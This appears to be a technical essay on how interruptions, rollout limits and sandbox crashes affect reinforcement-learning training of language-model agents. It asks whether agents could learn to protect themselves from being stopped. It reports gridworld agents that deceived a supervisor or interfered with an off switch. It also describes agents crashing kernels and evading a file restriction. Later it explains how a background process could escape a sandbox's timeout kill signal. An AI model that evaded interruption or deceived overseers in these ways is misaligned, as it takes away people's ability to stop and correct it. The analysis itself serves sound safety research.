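Evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they earned less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. However, ignoring interference can be a disadvantage. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky that makes most of its later actions random, and the two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky.

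These results mostly do not apply to a language-model agent whose container crashes. Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the interruption overrides an action. Langlois and Everitt note that if designers instead treat the interruption as a change in the state of the environment, Q-learning learns to account for it. A crash is an event in the environment that ends the agent's reward without overriding any of its actions.

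Most language-model agents also train with policy gradients, which neither paper fully covers. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in a small environment that tended to pick the actions the agent ranked lowest. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. But that difficulty comes from the overridden actions. When a rollout simply ends, the record contains only actions the agent chose, so the formula with −R ∇p should apply. Any indifference to crashes then has to come from how the trainer scores or removes the crashed rollouts.

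### How protective behaviour gets started

Animals, too, can learn to avoid something that comes without warning. In experiments Murray Sidman published in 1953, rats received brief shocks at regular intervals with no warning signal, and each press of a lever postponed the next shock. The rats learned to keep pressing. In a 1966 study by Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline, shocks came at random times, and pressing the lever only made them less frequent for a while, so a shock could still come right after a press. Rats still learned to press, apparently because pressing reduced the overall frequency of shocks.

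*Effects of Food-Deprivation on Free-Operant Avoidance Behavior* (Leander, 1971) later used both procedures to keep rats pressing. Rats don't need a warning of danger to keep responding, but a signal of safety can help. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, each response gave rats a period without shocks, usually marked by a signal. The experimenters compared this with sessions in which the safe period had no signal, and concluded that the signal itself reinforced the response.

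In training, too, a lower rate of bad outcomes can be enough to reinforce a behaviour, but the parallel has limits. A rat receives many shocks in one session and can adjust as it goes, whereas an interruption usually ends the rollout, and the update compares outcomes later, across rollouts. A rat in a bare cage will also press the lever by accident sooner or later, while an agent in a sandbox has a vast number of possible commands, very few of which would protect it.

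Training can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the rollouts. Çağatan and Zhao saw this in a boat race where the agent was supposed to sail around a track but could also collect points by moving back and forth over one tile. Models of every size they trained settled on moving back and forth. The models never completed a lap, so training could not reinforce doing so. In another gridworld, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed a similar outcome but did not prevent it.

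The same obstacle applies to self-protection. If an agent takes a protective action in one rollout out of a thousand, the action appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Any benefit is visible only if an interruption also hits one of the other rollouts in the group. If interruptions affect 1% of unprotected rollouts, both happen in about one group in 1,850. The update also pushes weakly on rare actions. With two options, the average push towards the better one is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often the agent already chooses it. The push is 250 times weaker when q is one in a thousand than when it is one in two.

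Even a common protective action may have too small an effect on reward to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks, and in half its rollouts it does something that removes a 1% risk of interruption. Those rollouts earn 0.005 more reward on average. Since the rewards are all 0 or 1, chance alone would produce a difference of about that size in 40,000 rollouts. If the risk is 0.1%, the corresponding number is 4 million. Pu and colleagues' main run used 259,200 rollouts in total. Training updates the agent whether or not a difference is statistically significant, so a small effect can still add up, but random variation could easily outweigh it in a run of that size.

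Language models have one advantage over an agent that explores at random because they were trained on a great deal of text about computers. They can probably already save intermediate results, limit a program's memory or keep a job running after a connection drops. Such actions are likely to appear in rollouts without special exploration, and most are just good engineering. Disabling a monitor is presumably much rarer, especially if the task gives the agent no reason to look for one.

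It is hard to judge from behaviour alone how a model regards interruption before it is trained on a task. Çağatan and Zhao gave four models the off-switch gridworld without explaining its rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score, apparently because it was indifferent to being stopped. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when the tile froze it, it concluded that it had collected the object. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on this task, so their results leave open whether a language model would learn to press the button.

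## Step, token and time limits

Trainers limit the length of a rollout because some agents would otherwise never stop, and because long rollouts take a lot of time and memory. A trainer that waits for a whole batch before updating the model has to wait for the slowest rollout. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay the straggler problem. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left solved examples of more than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns out of its fine-tuning data, because these were only about 5% of the solved examples but were the most likely to exhaust the processors' memory.

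Published limits range from 40 to 150 steps and from 20 to 90 minutes. The earliest in the table are from *DeepSWE* (2025), an open coding agent that the cloud company Together AI trained with a team called Agentica. (A later benchmark has the same name.) All the recipes use software tasks, but Pu and colleagues also use AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in everyday apps, and Zhang and colleagues add terminal and office work.

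| Source | Model | Steps | Tokens | Time | Rollout that exceeds a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | not given | not given | 20 min | masked |
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | 40, later 80 | 65k, later 131k | not given | growing deduction from step 10 |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 150 | 108k | 90 min | half the earned reward |
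| Pu and colleagues, September 2026, apps | Qwen3-14B | 50 | 32k | not given | 0 |
| Pu and colleagues, September 2026, software | Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 36k | 90 min | −0.2 for a timeout or no patch |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026, coding and terminal | Qwen3.5-27B | 150 | 128k, later 96k | 60 min | 0.8 of the earned reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026, office | Qwen3.5-27B | 150, later 50 | 128k, later 64k | 60 min | 0 |

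The token figures are only roughly comparable, because some cover the whole context window and others leave out the prompt.

### How often limits bind

A limit affects training directly only if rollouts reach it, and few developers publish how often that happens. Pu and colleagues report it for their main run on AppWorld. The 32,768-token cap stopped an average of 0.18% of rollouts per training step, or about five of 2,880, and at most 2.5% in any step. The average rollout used about 11,000 tokens, a third of the cap.

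The 50-turn limit in the same run probably stopped more rollouts. Rollouts averaged 42.5 turns over the whole run and got shorter as training went on, so the early ones were probably even closer to the limit. But by the last training step, the average reward was 0.997. If a rollout that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0, which is what Pu and colleagues give an agent stuck in a loop, the turn limit could have stopped at most 0.3% of rollouts at that step.

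Song and colleagues report a far higher rate. Early in their reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ran out of tokens or turns before the agent submitted anything. When the researchers tested the unfinished work, 24.3% of these rollouts had already fixed the bug, so nearly 5% of all rollouts contained a working fix that received no reward. The other cut-off rollouts had no working fix to submit, though some might have produced one with a higher limit.

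Song and colleagues allowed three times as many turns and about three times as many tokens, so a tight budget doesn't explain the difference between the two. Their tasks were harder, and their agents kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. Song and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of confidence and to tests that were too strict for the agents to pass.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often rollouts reached their limits, but they do report average lengths. In feature development, where an agent implements a whole feature from a written specification, rollouts averaged about 85,000 tokens early in training, under a cap of about 98,000. If both figures count the same tokens, the cap probably stopped a sizeable share of those rollouts. Office rollouts in the same run averaged seven to eight steps, so a limit of 50 steps would rarely have stopped one.

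### Masking cut-off rollouts

Masking rollouts that hit a limit began in training on single answers, where DAPO's version is known as overlong filtering. Together AI extended it to agents as compact filtering, which masked any rollout that filled the context window, reached the maximum number of steps or ran for 20 minutes, even if the agent's patch would have passed the tests.

One of Together AI's reasons for filtering is that an agent can succeed by luck. It may find the right fix in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit random files until it runs out of steps. Rewarding that rollout would reinforce the random edits along with the fix, and Together AI argues that such habits build up until the reward collapses. If only submitted work counts, the agent has a reason to test its patch until it is confident enough to submit. In a comparison on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than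 the final agent, filtering prevented or delayed the collapse.

The other reason is that filtering discourages long deliberation at any one step. In a training run with filtering, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose, so tokens per step fell sharply. The trained agent often used about 2,000 tokens on a difficult step, such as diagnosing a bug, and only 100 to 200 on a simple one, such as running a script. One would expect this if the context window is the constraint, because an agent that writes less at each step can take more steps before the window is full. But Together AI shows these lengths only for a run with filtering, so the change might have happened without filtering.

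During training, Together AI also gave the tests used for grading only five minutes to run, compared with 30 in the official benchmark, so a correct patch could score 0 if its tests were slow.

Masking worked badly for Song and colleagues, whose training collapsed when cut-off rollouts received no reward, including in a run that copied Together AI's rule. They attribute the difference to Together AI having started with a general model and fairly simple tasks, while they started with a model already fine-tuned on long solutions to varied problems.

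Golubev and colleagues found that the longest rollouts in their runs often came from an agent repeating itself in a loop. They suggest that if the trainer discards those rollouts, nothing in the update discourages looping, and loops can become more common. Cut-off answers likewise became more common in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

Masking is probably safe when few rollouts reach the limit and risky when a fifth of them do. This is hard to check against the one case where masking clearly helped, because Together AI did not report what share of rollouts it masked.

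### Scoring what the agent had done

Zhang and colleagues treat a limit differently depending on the task. In the table, r is the reward that the tests or graders give the work, whether or not it is finished.

| How the rollout ends | Tasks | Reward | Used in the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | all | r | yes |
| It exceeds a budget | office | 0 | yes |
| It exceeds a budget | coding and terminal | 0.8r | yes |
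| The infrastructure fails | all | 0 | no |

Coding and terminal rollouts can also end early. Once at least 80% of a group has finished, the trainer stops any remaining rollout that has run for at least 2,400 seconds, instead of allowing the full 3,600. Each group has eight rollouts, so seven must finish before the rule applies, and it can cut off only the last one. How long that rollout gets depends partly on how fast the other seven were. Zhang and colleagues turned the rule off when they tested their agents on feature development.

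Office work is treated more strictly because its tasks are usually short, so an agent that exceeds its budget has often been repeating tool calls or writing invalid ones. Zhang and colleagues adopted the 50-step limit after a series of breakdowns. At training step 93, one office rollout earned the full reward even though the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. By training step 95, every office rollout in the batch contained rejected calls.

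The designers went back to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, but performance deteriorated again by training step 146. They then cut the agent's step limit from 150 to 50 and halved the token budget, but the reward collapsed again at training step 187. Training stabilised only when they ended each rollout at its first malformed call and scored it 0. That rule is itself a severe behaviour-contingent interruption. An agent can avoid it by writing valid calls, as the designers wanted.

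Training can still discourage an unfinished rollout that earns partial credit. Zhang and colleagues compare each rollout's reward with the mean of the other seven in its group. A cut-off rollout with a working patch gets 0.8, so its advantage is negative if at least six of the others earn the full reward (0.8 − 6/7 ≈ −0.06). If only five do, its advantage is about +0.09. The agent therefore learns to avoid exceeding the limit on tasks it usually solves, while a working patch on a harder task still gets some reinforcement.

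The same comparison is harsher under the rule of Song and colleagues, who test the unfinished work and halve its reward. In their groups of four, a cut-off rollout with a working patch has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.67, or −0.17, if two of the other three rollouts pass, and +0.17 if only one does. Training was stable under this rule but not when cut-off rollouts earned nothing.

Golubev and colleagues charge for length long before the limit. From step 10 onwards, they subtract

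(steps taken − 10) / (maximum steps − 10)

from the ordinary reward of 0 or 1. With a maximum of 40, a correct patch is worth 0.5 at step 25 and nothing at step 40. A wrong patch that the agent submits before step 10 is also worth 0, and a wrong patch at step 40 is worth −1. The second stage of training raised the maximum to 80, which made extra steps cheaper: a correct patch at step 40 was now worth 0.57.

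This deduction can encourage the agent to give up early on tasks it can't solve, which the multiplying rules avoid. If all ten attempts at a task fail, an ordinary reward gives each an advantage of zero. With the deduction, the attempt that failed soonest has the best score, so the update favours it. Multiplying a reward of 0 by 0.8 or 0.5 still gives 0, so a failed rollout gets the same reward whether or not it reaches the limit. For the second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the agent had never solved, which would have reduced the problem.

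### What the agent can see

An agent can plan around a limit only if it has some idea where the limit is. The system prompt that Golubev and colleagues print contains no mention of a maximum number of steps. After each command, the agent sees its current directory and the open file, but not how many steps it has used. It could count its own turns, but it wouldn't know how many remained.

Song and colleagues give their agent a counter that shows the current step, the maximum and the number of steps left at the end of every turn. They cite earlier work in which such information helped agents plan. The counter also follows the advice in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* for limits that are part of the task. Without it, an agent with 100 steps left and an agent with one step left may see the same situation, although only the second needs to submit at once. Under the half-reward rule, a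 working patch earns 1 if the agent submits it at the last step and 0.5 if the agent leaves it for the trainer to collect.

The agents that Song and colleagues trained with a counter showing their remaining budget took more turns as training went on. In tests with a maximum of 150 turns, the trained model's rollout lengths peaked at 120 to 140 turns, while the original model tended to submit sooner. The trained model also ran more commands and made more edits, which suggests that it spent the extra turns on testing and debugging. This is some evidence against the worry that agents will hurry or cut corners as they see their budget run down, though the worry is reasonable given the robot in *Time Limits* that threw itself forward at a deadline.

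The agent's longer rollouts passed less often than its shorter ones. This doesn't show that the agent became careless near the limit, because difficult tasks both take longer and fail more often. The results also don't separate the effect of the counter from the effect of the reward, so they aren't good evidence that visible budgets make agents rush. Because the counter covers only turns, the results provide little evidence about models that can see how many tokens they have left.

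### Longer rollouts, more submissions

If limits mainly taught agents to be quick, rollouts should get shorter during training. In most of these runs they got longer. Zhang and colleagues compared the first 20 training steps of Qwen3.8-27B with steps 180 to 200 and found that the agent took more steps in every kind of task:

| Tasks | Steps, early | Steps, late | Tokens per step, early | Tokens per step, late |
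|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 46.6 | 62.3 | 535 | 661 |
| Terminal | 14.9 | 16.1 | 1,053 | 1,364 |
| Feature development | 77.4 | 110.7 | 514 | 333 |
| Office | 6.7 | 8.4 | 1,126 | 1,037 |

The likely reason is that extra work often improves the result. An agent that runs one more test may find a mistake, and if it is far from the limit, the extra step carries no penalty. On one bug-fixing task in this comparison, an early version of the model stopped after ten steps with a fix that failed a hidden test, while a later version took 32 steps, checked unusual cases and passed.

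The agent wrote much less per step only in feature development, where rollouts were closest to the token cap. There it took 43% more steps, while the total length of its rollouts fell slightly. Together AI also saw more steps with fewer tokens in each. In bug fixing, where the agent started further from the cap, it wrote more per step. This pattern would fit agents learning to economise on whichever budget is short, but four kinds of task in one run are weak evidence.

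Pu and colleagues' AppWorld rollouts are the exception on overall length, since they became shorter. Even so, the trained agent could make use of a larger budget than it had in training. When Pu and colleagues doubled the limit to 100 turns and raised the token cap to about 61,000 at test time, the success rate on the harder test set rose from 54.6% to 66.1%. Most of the gain came on the hardest tasks and on apps that were not used in training.

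Agents more reliably learn to submit. In the second stage of Golubev and colleagues' training, average rollout length and the number of rollouts that ended with a submit command both grew, even though the deduction for extra steps still applied. Some of the submitted patches may have been doubtful. Golubev and colleagues note that a reward based only on success encourages an agent to submit a patch even when it is unlikely to work. With a reward of 0 or 1, submitting a doubtful patch can only help, because an agent that never submits gets 0 anyway.

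### Why finishing is the learned response

Step, token and time limits are the most common interruptions that depend on what the agent does, because every rollout has at least one limit and everything the agent does counts towards it. Crashes are less common because they require a fault, and most commands don't trigger one.

Limits also give training a contrast between finished and cut-off rollouts of the same task. If 20% of rollouts hit a limit independently of one another, 59% of groups of four contain both kinds. In practice cut-offs cluster on difficult tasks, so the true share is lower, but it is still far above the one group in 1,850 in the earlier example of a rare protective action. The agent also doesn't have to discover the useful response, which is to submit, since most rollouts already end with a submission.

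An agent can do little about a limit except submit before reaching it. The software that counts steps and tokens usually runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't reach it. The agent can get more done before the limit by combining commands. In Zhang and colleagues' terminal tasks, one step can contain a batch of shell commands, and rollouts average about 15 steps. In bug fixing, where each step allows a single tool call, they average 47 or more. But neither combining commands nor writing less changes the limit. In the terms of the previous section, the agent can change the length of its rollout, T, but can't act on the source of the stop.

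Time limits on individual commands leave more room for other responses. Zhang and colleagues allow 300 seconds for each tool call. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service in which a small server inside the container runs the agent's commands and enforces time limits by sending a kill signal to the command's whole process group. Because the server shares a container with the agent's commands, an agent with enough permissions might be able to interfere with it. A program that moves itself into a separate process group would normally escape the signal without special permissions.

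An agent that learned to start programs in the background would avoid being stopped by a timeout without finishing sooner, so command timeouts fit the argument about self-protection more closely than step limits do. But programmers also routinely start long jobs in the background and check on them later, and Zhang and colleagues' prompt for terminal tasks includes an instruction to poll long commands.

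## How often sandboxes crash or fail to start

Few developers publish how often their sandboxes crash or fail to start. The most detailed count comes from Amazon, where Yan and colleagues created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. Three in five were grading sandboxes, in which no agent worked.

The runs belonged to four campaigns. For campaigns A to C, the researchers compared the number of logged sandbox failures with the number of attempts to start an agent session, counting each retry as a new attempt. For campaign D, they counted the starts that obtained a container, whether or not the container worked.

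| Campaign | Runs | Starts | Logged failures | Success per start | Success with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 81,102 | 218 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| B | 16 | 42,409 | 1,282 | 96.98% | 99.65% |
| C | 35 | 453,155 | 40,039 | 91.16% | at least 96.69% |
| D | 39 | 1,036,028 | not given | 69.5% | not given |

In campaign D, whether a rollout had trouble starting depended mostly on which run it belonged to, so the campaign's overall figure is misleading on its own. Twelve of the 39 runs went through incidents in which the cluster refused new containers, and every refusal led to retries that counted as further starts. The other 27 runs got a sandbox on 99.7% of starts. By subtraction, the 12 affected runs made just over half of the campaign's starts and got a sandbox on about 42% of them.

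Failures also clustered in time. In campaign C, the first try failed for about 6% of requests, and 54% of the retries failed too. If failures were independent, only about 6% of the retries would have failed. The rate was presumably higher because whatever had blocked the first try was still broken.

### Failures before the first action

The 40,039 failures in campaign C break down as follows:

- 39,834 were refused requests to create a container.
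- 203 were containers that did not become ready in time.
- One was an evicted container, meaning that the cluster removed it.
- One was an unreachable daemon, the small program inside the sandbox that runs the agent's commands.

Kubernetes, the software that manages Amazon's containers, passes each creation request to services called admission webhooks, which can check or change it. In the error records that Yan and colleagues sampled, requests failed because Kubernetes could not reach these services.

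In all but two of these cases, the agent had not yet issued a command, so there was no behaviour for training to discourage. The failure rates of 8.8% per start in campaign C and 30% in campaign D are therefore almost no evidence of whether agents learn to protect themselves.

Some starts fail only because they exceed a time limit. In one set of Amazon's records, the median time to create a container was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download its image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. In a separate check of 280 tasks, nine ended without a verdict because they exceeded a 120-second limit that included the download.

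The type of sandbox also matters. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the virtual machine slowest. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and they ran scripted commands in a benchmark, not a training run. They measured delays, not failures, but a deadline that is generous for one type of sandbox could be too short for another.

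Failed starts slow training considerably. In a production run at Alibaba on more than 3,000 graphics processors, Gao and colleagues found long start-up failures in seven of 60 iterations. In a smaller run they profiled, iterations averaged 366 seconds without failures and 513 seconds when environments failed. After they stored copies of the images closer to the machines, more than 99.99% of starts succeeded.

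Amazon's sandboxes also came to start more reliably. In load tests without agents, one early configuration of its system delivered only 4,087 of 10,000 sandboxes requested in a burst, while the current version delivered all of them. The two tests differed in several ways, so they don't show which change helped. In a load test reported by Peng and colleagues, all 1,000 sandboxes started. Developers seem able to prevent most failed starts, and they have good reason to, because expensive processors sit idle while a run waits.

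### Crashes while the agent is working

Campaign C's log has at most two failures that an agent could have influenced, the evicted container and the unreachable daemon. That would be one crash in more than 200,000 starts, an implausibly low rate.

One reason for doubt is that the log kept only the first line of each error. Another is that Yan and colleagues did not match starts to individual sandboxes. In campaign C, 413,116 starts had no logged failure, but the rollout records show only 396,810 sandboxes. The researchers could not classify the difference of 16,306, or 3.6% of all starts. It may mostly reflect differences in counting between the two sets of records, but it is about 80 times the number of logged failures other than refused requests, so it could include many crashes.

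An appendix describes 41 incidents and warns that they are not a representative census. Several began with a command of the kind an agent might write:

- If a command opened a block of text in the shell and never closed it, the old version of the daemon waited for 300 seconds.
- If a command timed out, the processes it had started could survive and leave the sandbox stuck, even though the sandbox still passed its health checks.
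- If a command produced endless output, it could use up the memory and kill the daemon. In a test with a limit of 2 GiB, this took less than ten seconds.

Yan and colleagues have since fixed most of these problems. An agent could also harmlessly avoid these failures by writing valid commands and limiting their output.

Other incidents ended whole training jobs. An extension of campaign D lost 19 jobs, and later another eight, while engineers were updating the cluster's machines. Ten more jobs stalled until a 100-minute timeout removed them. At its peak, campaign D had about 64 rollouts in progress per job. If the extension was similar, the 27 jobs lost during the updates had about 1,700 unfinished rollouts. The agents had no influence on these failures, and the unfinished rollouts were presumably never used in a training update.

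Auditing rollouts can reveal sandbox faults that a log of failed starts misses. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes early training of the previous version of its coding model. In a sample of rollouts from that training, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The developers had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it.

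One cause was a shortage of disk space. At peak times the disks were 95% full, and the machines were deleting old files almost continuously. Some sandboxes became so slow that they timed out, which made 6–7% of all rollouts invalid. The team doesn't say how many of these timeouts happened during start-up and how many while the agent was working. Deleting unneeded images earlier reduced the share of rollouts lost to these timeouts to below 1%. With other repairs, the share of rollouts with any sandbox failure fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

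An agent can carry on after a faulty response, so the 16% is not the share of rollouts that ended early. It also can't be compared directly with Amazon's rates, which count attempts to start a session. But it suggests that a developer who looks only at failed starts can miss most of the problems.

Besides the disk search that crashed a kernel at DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues describe a security exercise in which an agent was supposed to send its attack to a separate virtual machine, but ran it in its own container and crashed the kernel. Another agent tried to get around a file restriction by swapping the contents of two files at a low level, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Several containers can share one kernel, so one agent's mistake can end other agents' rollouts. The number of live containers on one DeepSeek machine peaked at 1,048 in a day, though they may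 not all have shared the same kernel.

### Memory limits in an evaluation

The clearest measurement of crashes that depend on the agent comes from evaluation, where a model attempts tasks but doesn't learn from them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports the results of running a Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with recommended memory and processing power. In the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory.

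Under the strictest resource limit, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error. The rate was 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The difference of 5.3 percentage points between the strictest limit and no cap roughly measures the share of attempts that failed because the agent used more than its allocation. The remaining 0.5% presumably had other causes.

Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate was within the noise. R was therefore close to zero for most of these attempts, so even in training the crashes would have put little pressure on the agent to avoid them.

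Beyond three times the recommended resources, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. With more memory, agents could use approaches that would not have fitted before. In one statistics task, some models installed a standard set of data-science libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. If both approaches appeared in one training group and crashes counted as failures, the update would favour the second, and the agent would learn to use less memory, much as agents near a token cap write less per step.

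The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. The success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

Amazon's training sandboxes also have a hard memory limit equal to the amount they are guaranteed. But most have far more than they need. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 1.9% of the memory requested. That average may not reflect short peaks, and some tasks do need more. In SWE-Gym, another collection of software tasks, the reference solutions to 22 tasks ran out of memory at 8 GiB and passed at 16 GiB.

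Developers may also accept some crashes to save money. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 sandboxes for ten days costs $3,362 on ordinary cloud machines and $673 on spot machines, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. An agent can't influence when the provider does this, although a shorter rollout is less likely to be interrupted. The sandbox will usually be idle at the time, waiting for the model's next command, so the agent would have little reason to connect the loss with anything it had just done.

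### Wrong results without a crash

A fault can also change the reward without stopping anything. At Kuaishou, settings applied when a sandbox started could override the system's own, causing some verifiers to read the wrong values. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, this corrupted the results of about 6–7% of samples and effectively flipped their rewards. After a fix, the rate fell below 1%.

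If such errors were random, they would weaken training more than crashes do. Suppose each verdict flips with probability f, whatever the agent did. An approach that really passes with probability p then appears to pass with probability

f + (1 − 2f) p

so the gap between two approaches shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f. With f at 6.5%, pass rates of 60% and 40% would appear as 58.7% and 41.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. Random crashes at the same rate, scored as 0, would leave a gap of 18.7 points. In practice a wrong setting probably affects every rollout of a task in the same way. If it makes all of them fail, the group's rewards are equal and the update learns nothing from it.

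Faults can also give the agent false information while it works. In the worst case at Kuaishou, a single sandbox error left about 40 steps of a rollout with blank responses. In all four of Amazon's campaigns, the daemon could report a failed command as successful. This bug occurred all 200 times that Yan and colleagues recreated the conditions for it, but they have no record of how often it occurred in training. An agent that gets such a report would probably go on as if the command had worked, and might lose its reward many steps later. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage in a supporting service, such as a package mirror, can also cause agents to fail their tasks and receive misleading rewards.

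Even a working sandbox can produce the wrong verdict. In SWE-bench Verified, the verdicts on 15 tasks depended on network access or processor limits, and Amazon's campaigns did not train on any of them. But in SWE-Gym, 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%) had the same problem.

Two other tasks had tests that passed an empty patch, and campaign D did train on those. Yan and colleagues checked the rewarded solutions to these tasks with better tests and found that 19–23% were wrong. These wrong solutions made up only 0.3–0.4% of all verdicts in the campaign. Amazon now checks before training that each task's reference solution passes and an empty patch fails.

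That check can't detect a fault that develops later in a single sandbox. In an experiment that reused grading sandboxes, a defective one was put back into service three times, and four incorrect scores of zero followed. The system deleted the sandbox before anyone could inspect it, so the engineers never found the cause.

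## Whether crashed rollouts are discarded or scored as failures

A crash can teach an agent to avoid crashes only if the trainer scores the lost rollout as a failure. Most developers who have published a rule for crashes discard these rollouts. But in April 2026, researchers audited the open-source libraries that training systems build on and found that several turned errors into rewards of 0, so the update treats them the same as wrong answers.

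### Published rules for excluding crashes

While training GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, the developers logged why rollouts failed and excluded those that failed because the environment had crashed. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule for a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. Upstage's developers exclude rollouts that fail because of file-system errors, container crashes or other infrastructure failures, since a poor reward that the model didn't cause adds noise to the advantages.

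If more than half of a group remains after rollouts are excluded, both teams fill the gaps with copies of the remaining rollouts. Otherwise they drop the whole group. A group of eight therefore needs at least five remaining rollouts to be kept.

Replacing a crashed rollout with a copy of another rollout adds no information, but it still keeps the crash out of training. In the earlier group of eight, three rollouts pass, four fail and one crashes. If the trainer copies a pass, that pass counts twice and the mean is 0.5. If it copies a failure, the mean is 0.375, the same as when the crashed rollout is rerun and fails.

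Outages tend to hit many sandboxes at once, as they did at Amazon, so a trainer probably loses many whole groups during an outage and hardly any otherwise. If crashes were independent, a trainer would rarely lose a whole group, since at a crash rate of 6%, four or more of eight rollouts would crash in about one group in 1,300.

Upstage's developers log a reason only for unsuccessful rollouts. A rollout that hits a fault may therefore be removed from its group if it fails, but it stays if the agent recovers and passes. Suppose one rollout in ten hits a fault, and half of all rollouts pass whether or not they hit one. If the trainer removes the rollouts that hit a fault and fail, the apparent pass rate rises from 50% to 52.6%.

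A larger gap in the rule is that a logged reason may show what failed but not whether the agent caused it. An agent can crash its container by filling the memory, and if the log records only the crash, the trainer drops the rollout. Neither team's published rule separates this case from a real infrastructure fault.

In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train models inside two complete agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which run in temporary remote sandboxes. They discard a rollout if its sandbox fails explicitly, for example with an HTTP error or a failed start, and exclude it from both the advantage calculation and the update.

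They don't make clear how they score timeouts. They list execution timeouts among the infrastructure failures unrelated to the model, but their rule for timeouts is only that the system ends the rollout when time runs out. The trainer might then grade whatever the agent left in the workspace, as in *SWE-Master*, an earlier project that Song also led, where unfinished work earned half its reward. It could instead score the rollout 0 or discard it.

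Another of their filters discards a rollout if its record has too many branches, on the assumption that the rollout got stuck in repeated or failed generation. The model may have caused the branching itself, because OpenClaw asks it to try again after a malformed tool call, and each abandoned attempt adds a branch. For office tasks, Zhang and colleagues instead ended a rollout at its first malformed call and scored the rollout 0.

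### How many rollouts one system excludes

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Huawei, trained one model separately in three agent programs. They excluded 7.1% of rollouts with Claude Code, 6.4% with OpenCode and 2.4% with the OpenHands SDK. Each task had a group of eight rollouts, so if exclusions were independent, about 45%, 41% and 18% of groups would have lost at least one.

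Du and colleagues keep the test scores of rollouts that reach a turn or token limit, but they count wall-clock timeouts as infrastructure failures and exclude those rollouts from both the advantages and the update. Timeouts were the main reason for exclusion with Claude Code, while with OpenCode the main reason was failures during environment setup. Setup failures are easy to classify because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

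The infrastructure probably didn't cause all of the timeouts. The three agent programs ran on the same sandbox system but had different mixes of failures, which Du and colleagues attribute partly to the programs themselves. In the OpenHands run, the agent's own work took up 91% of the average rollout's time. An agent that takes more turns or runs slower commands is presumably more likely to time out, so at least some of these timeouts depended on the agent's behaviour. The trainer doesn't penalise the agent for them.

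When Du and colleagues compared four sets of training tasks, they scored a validation task 0 if it was lost to a fault in the agent software. All four runs started from the same model, so their first scores should have been nearly identical, but they differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers counted only the tasks that had run, the difference shrank to 0.8 points. The correction changed individual runs' scores by as much as 5.2 points.

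In another run, a fault in setting up the tasks caused the validation reward to drop from 0.556 to 0.150, which looked like a model collapse. Only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the tests. A trainer that scored the untested rollouts as zero would have been updating the model on mostly false failures.

### Sorting crashes by cause

Pu and colleagues have the most careful published rule, because it asks who caused a fault. Their AppWorld agent writes Python programs that run on a shared server, and they point out that such an agent can itself cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. They therefore divide faults as follows:

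| The agent caused it: the rollout scores 0 | The server caused it: the trainer drops the rollout |
|---|---|
| The agent writes an infinite loop, or makes calls in a pattern that uses up the time | A worker process crashes or stops responding |
| The agent's own program runs out of memory | The system kills a worker because another rollout used up the memory |
| The agent's requests corrupt the state of its own rollout | Corrupted state spreads from one rollout to another |
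| | A request fails somewhere in the infrastructure |

The right-hand column is called a quarantine, and it takes effect before scoring. The server also prevents faults from spreading where possible. Each worker has its own memory limit, and the system replaces unhealthy workers.

An agent that corrupts only its own state gets a 0. If the corruption spreads to other rollouts, the rule protects the agents that didn't cause it, but it might also discard the rollout where it started.

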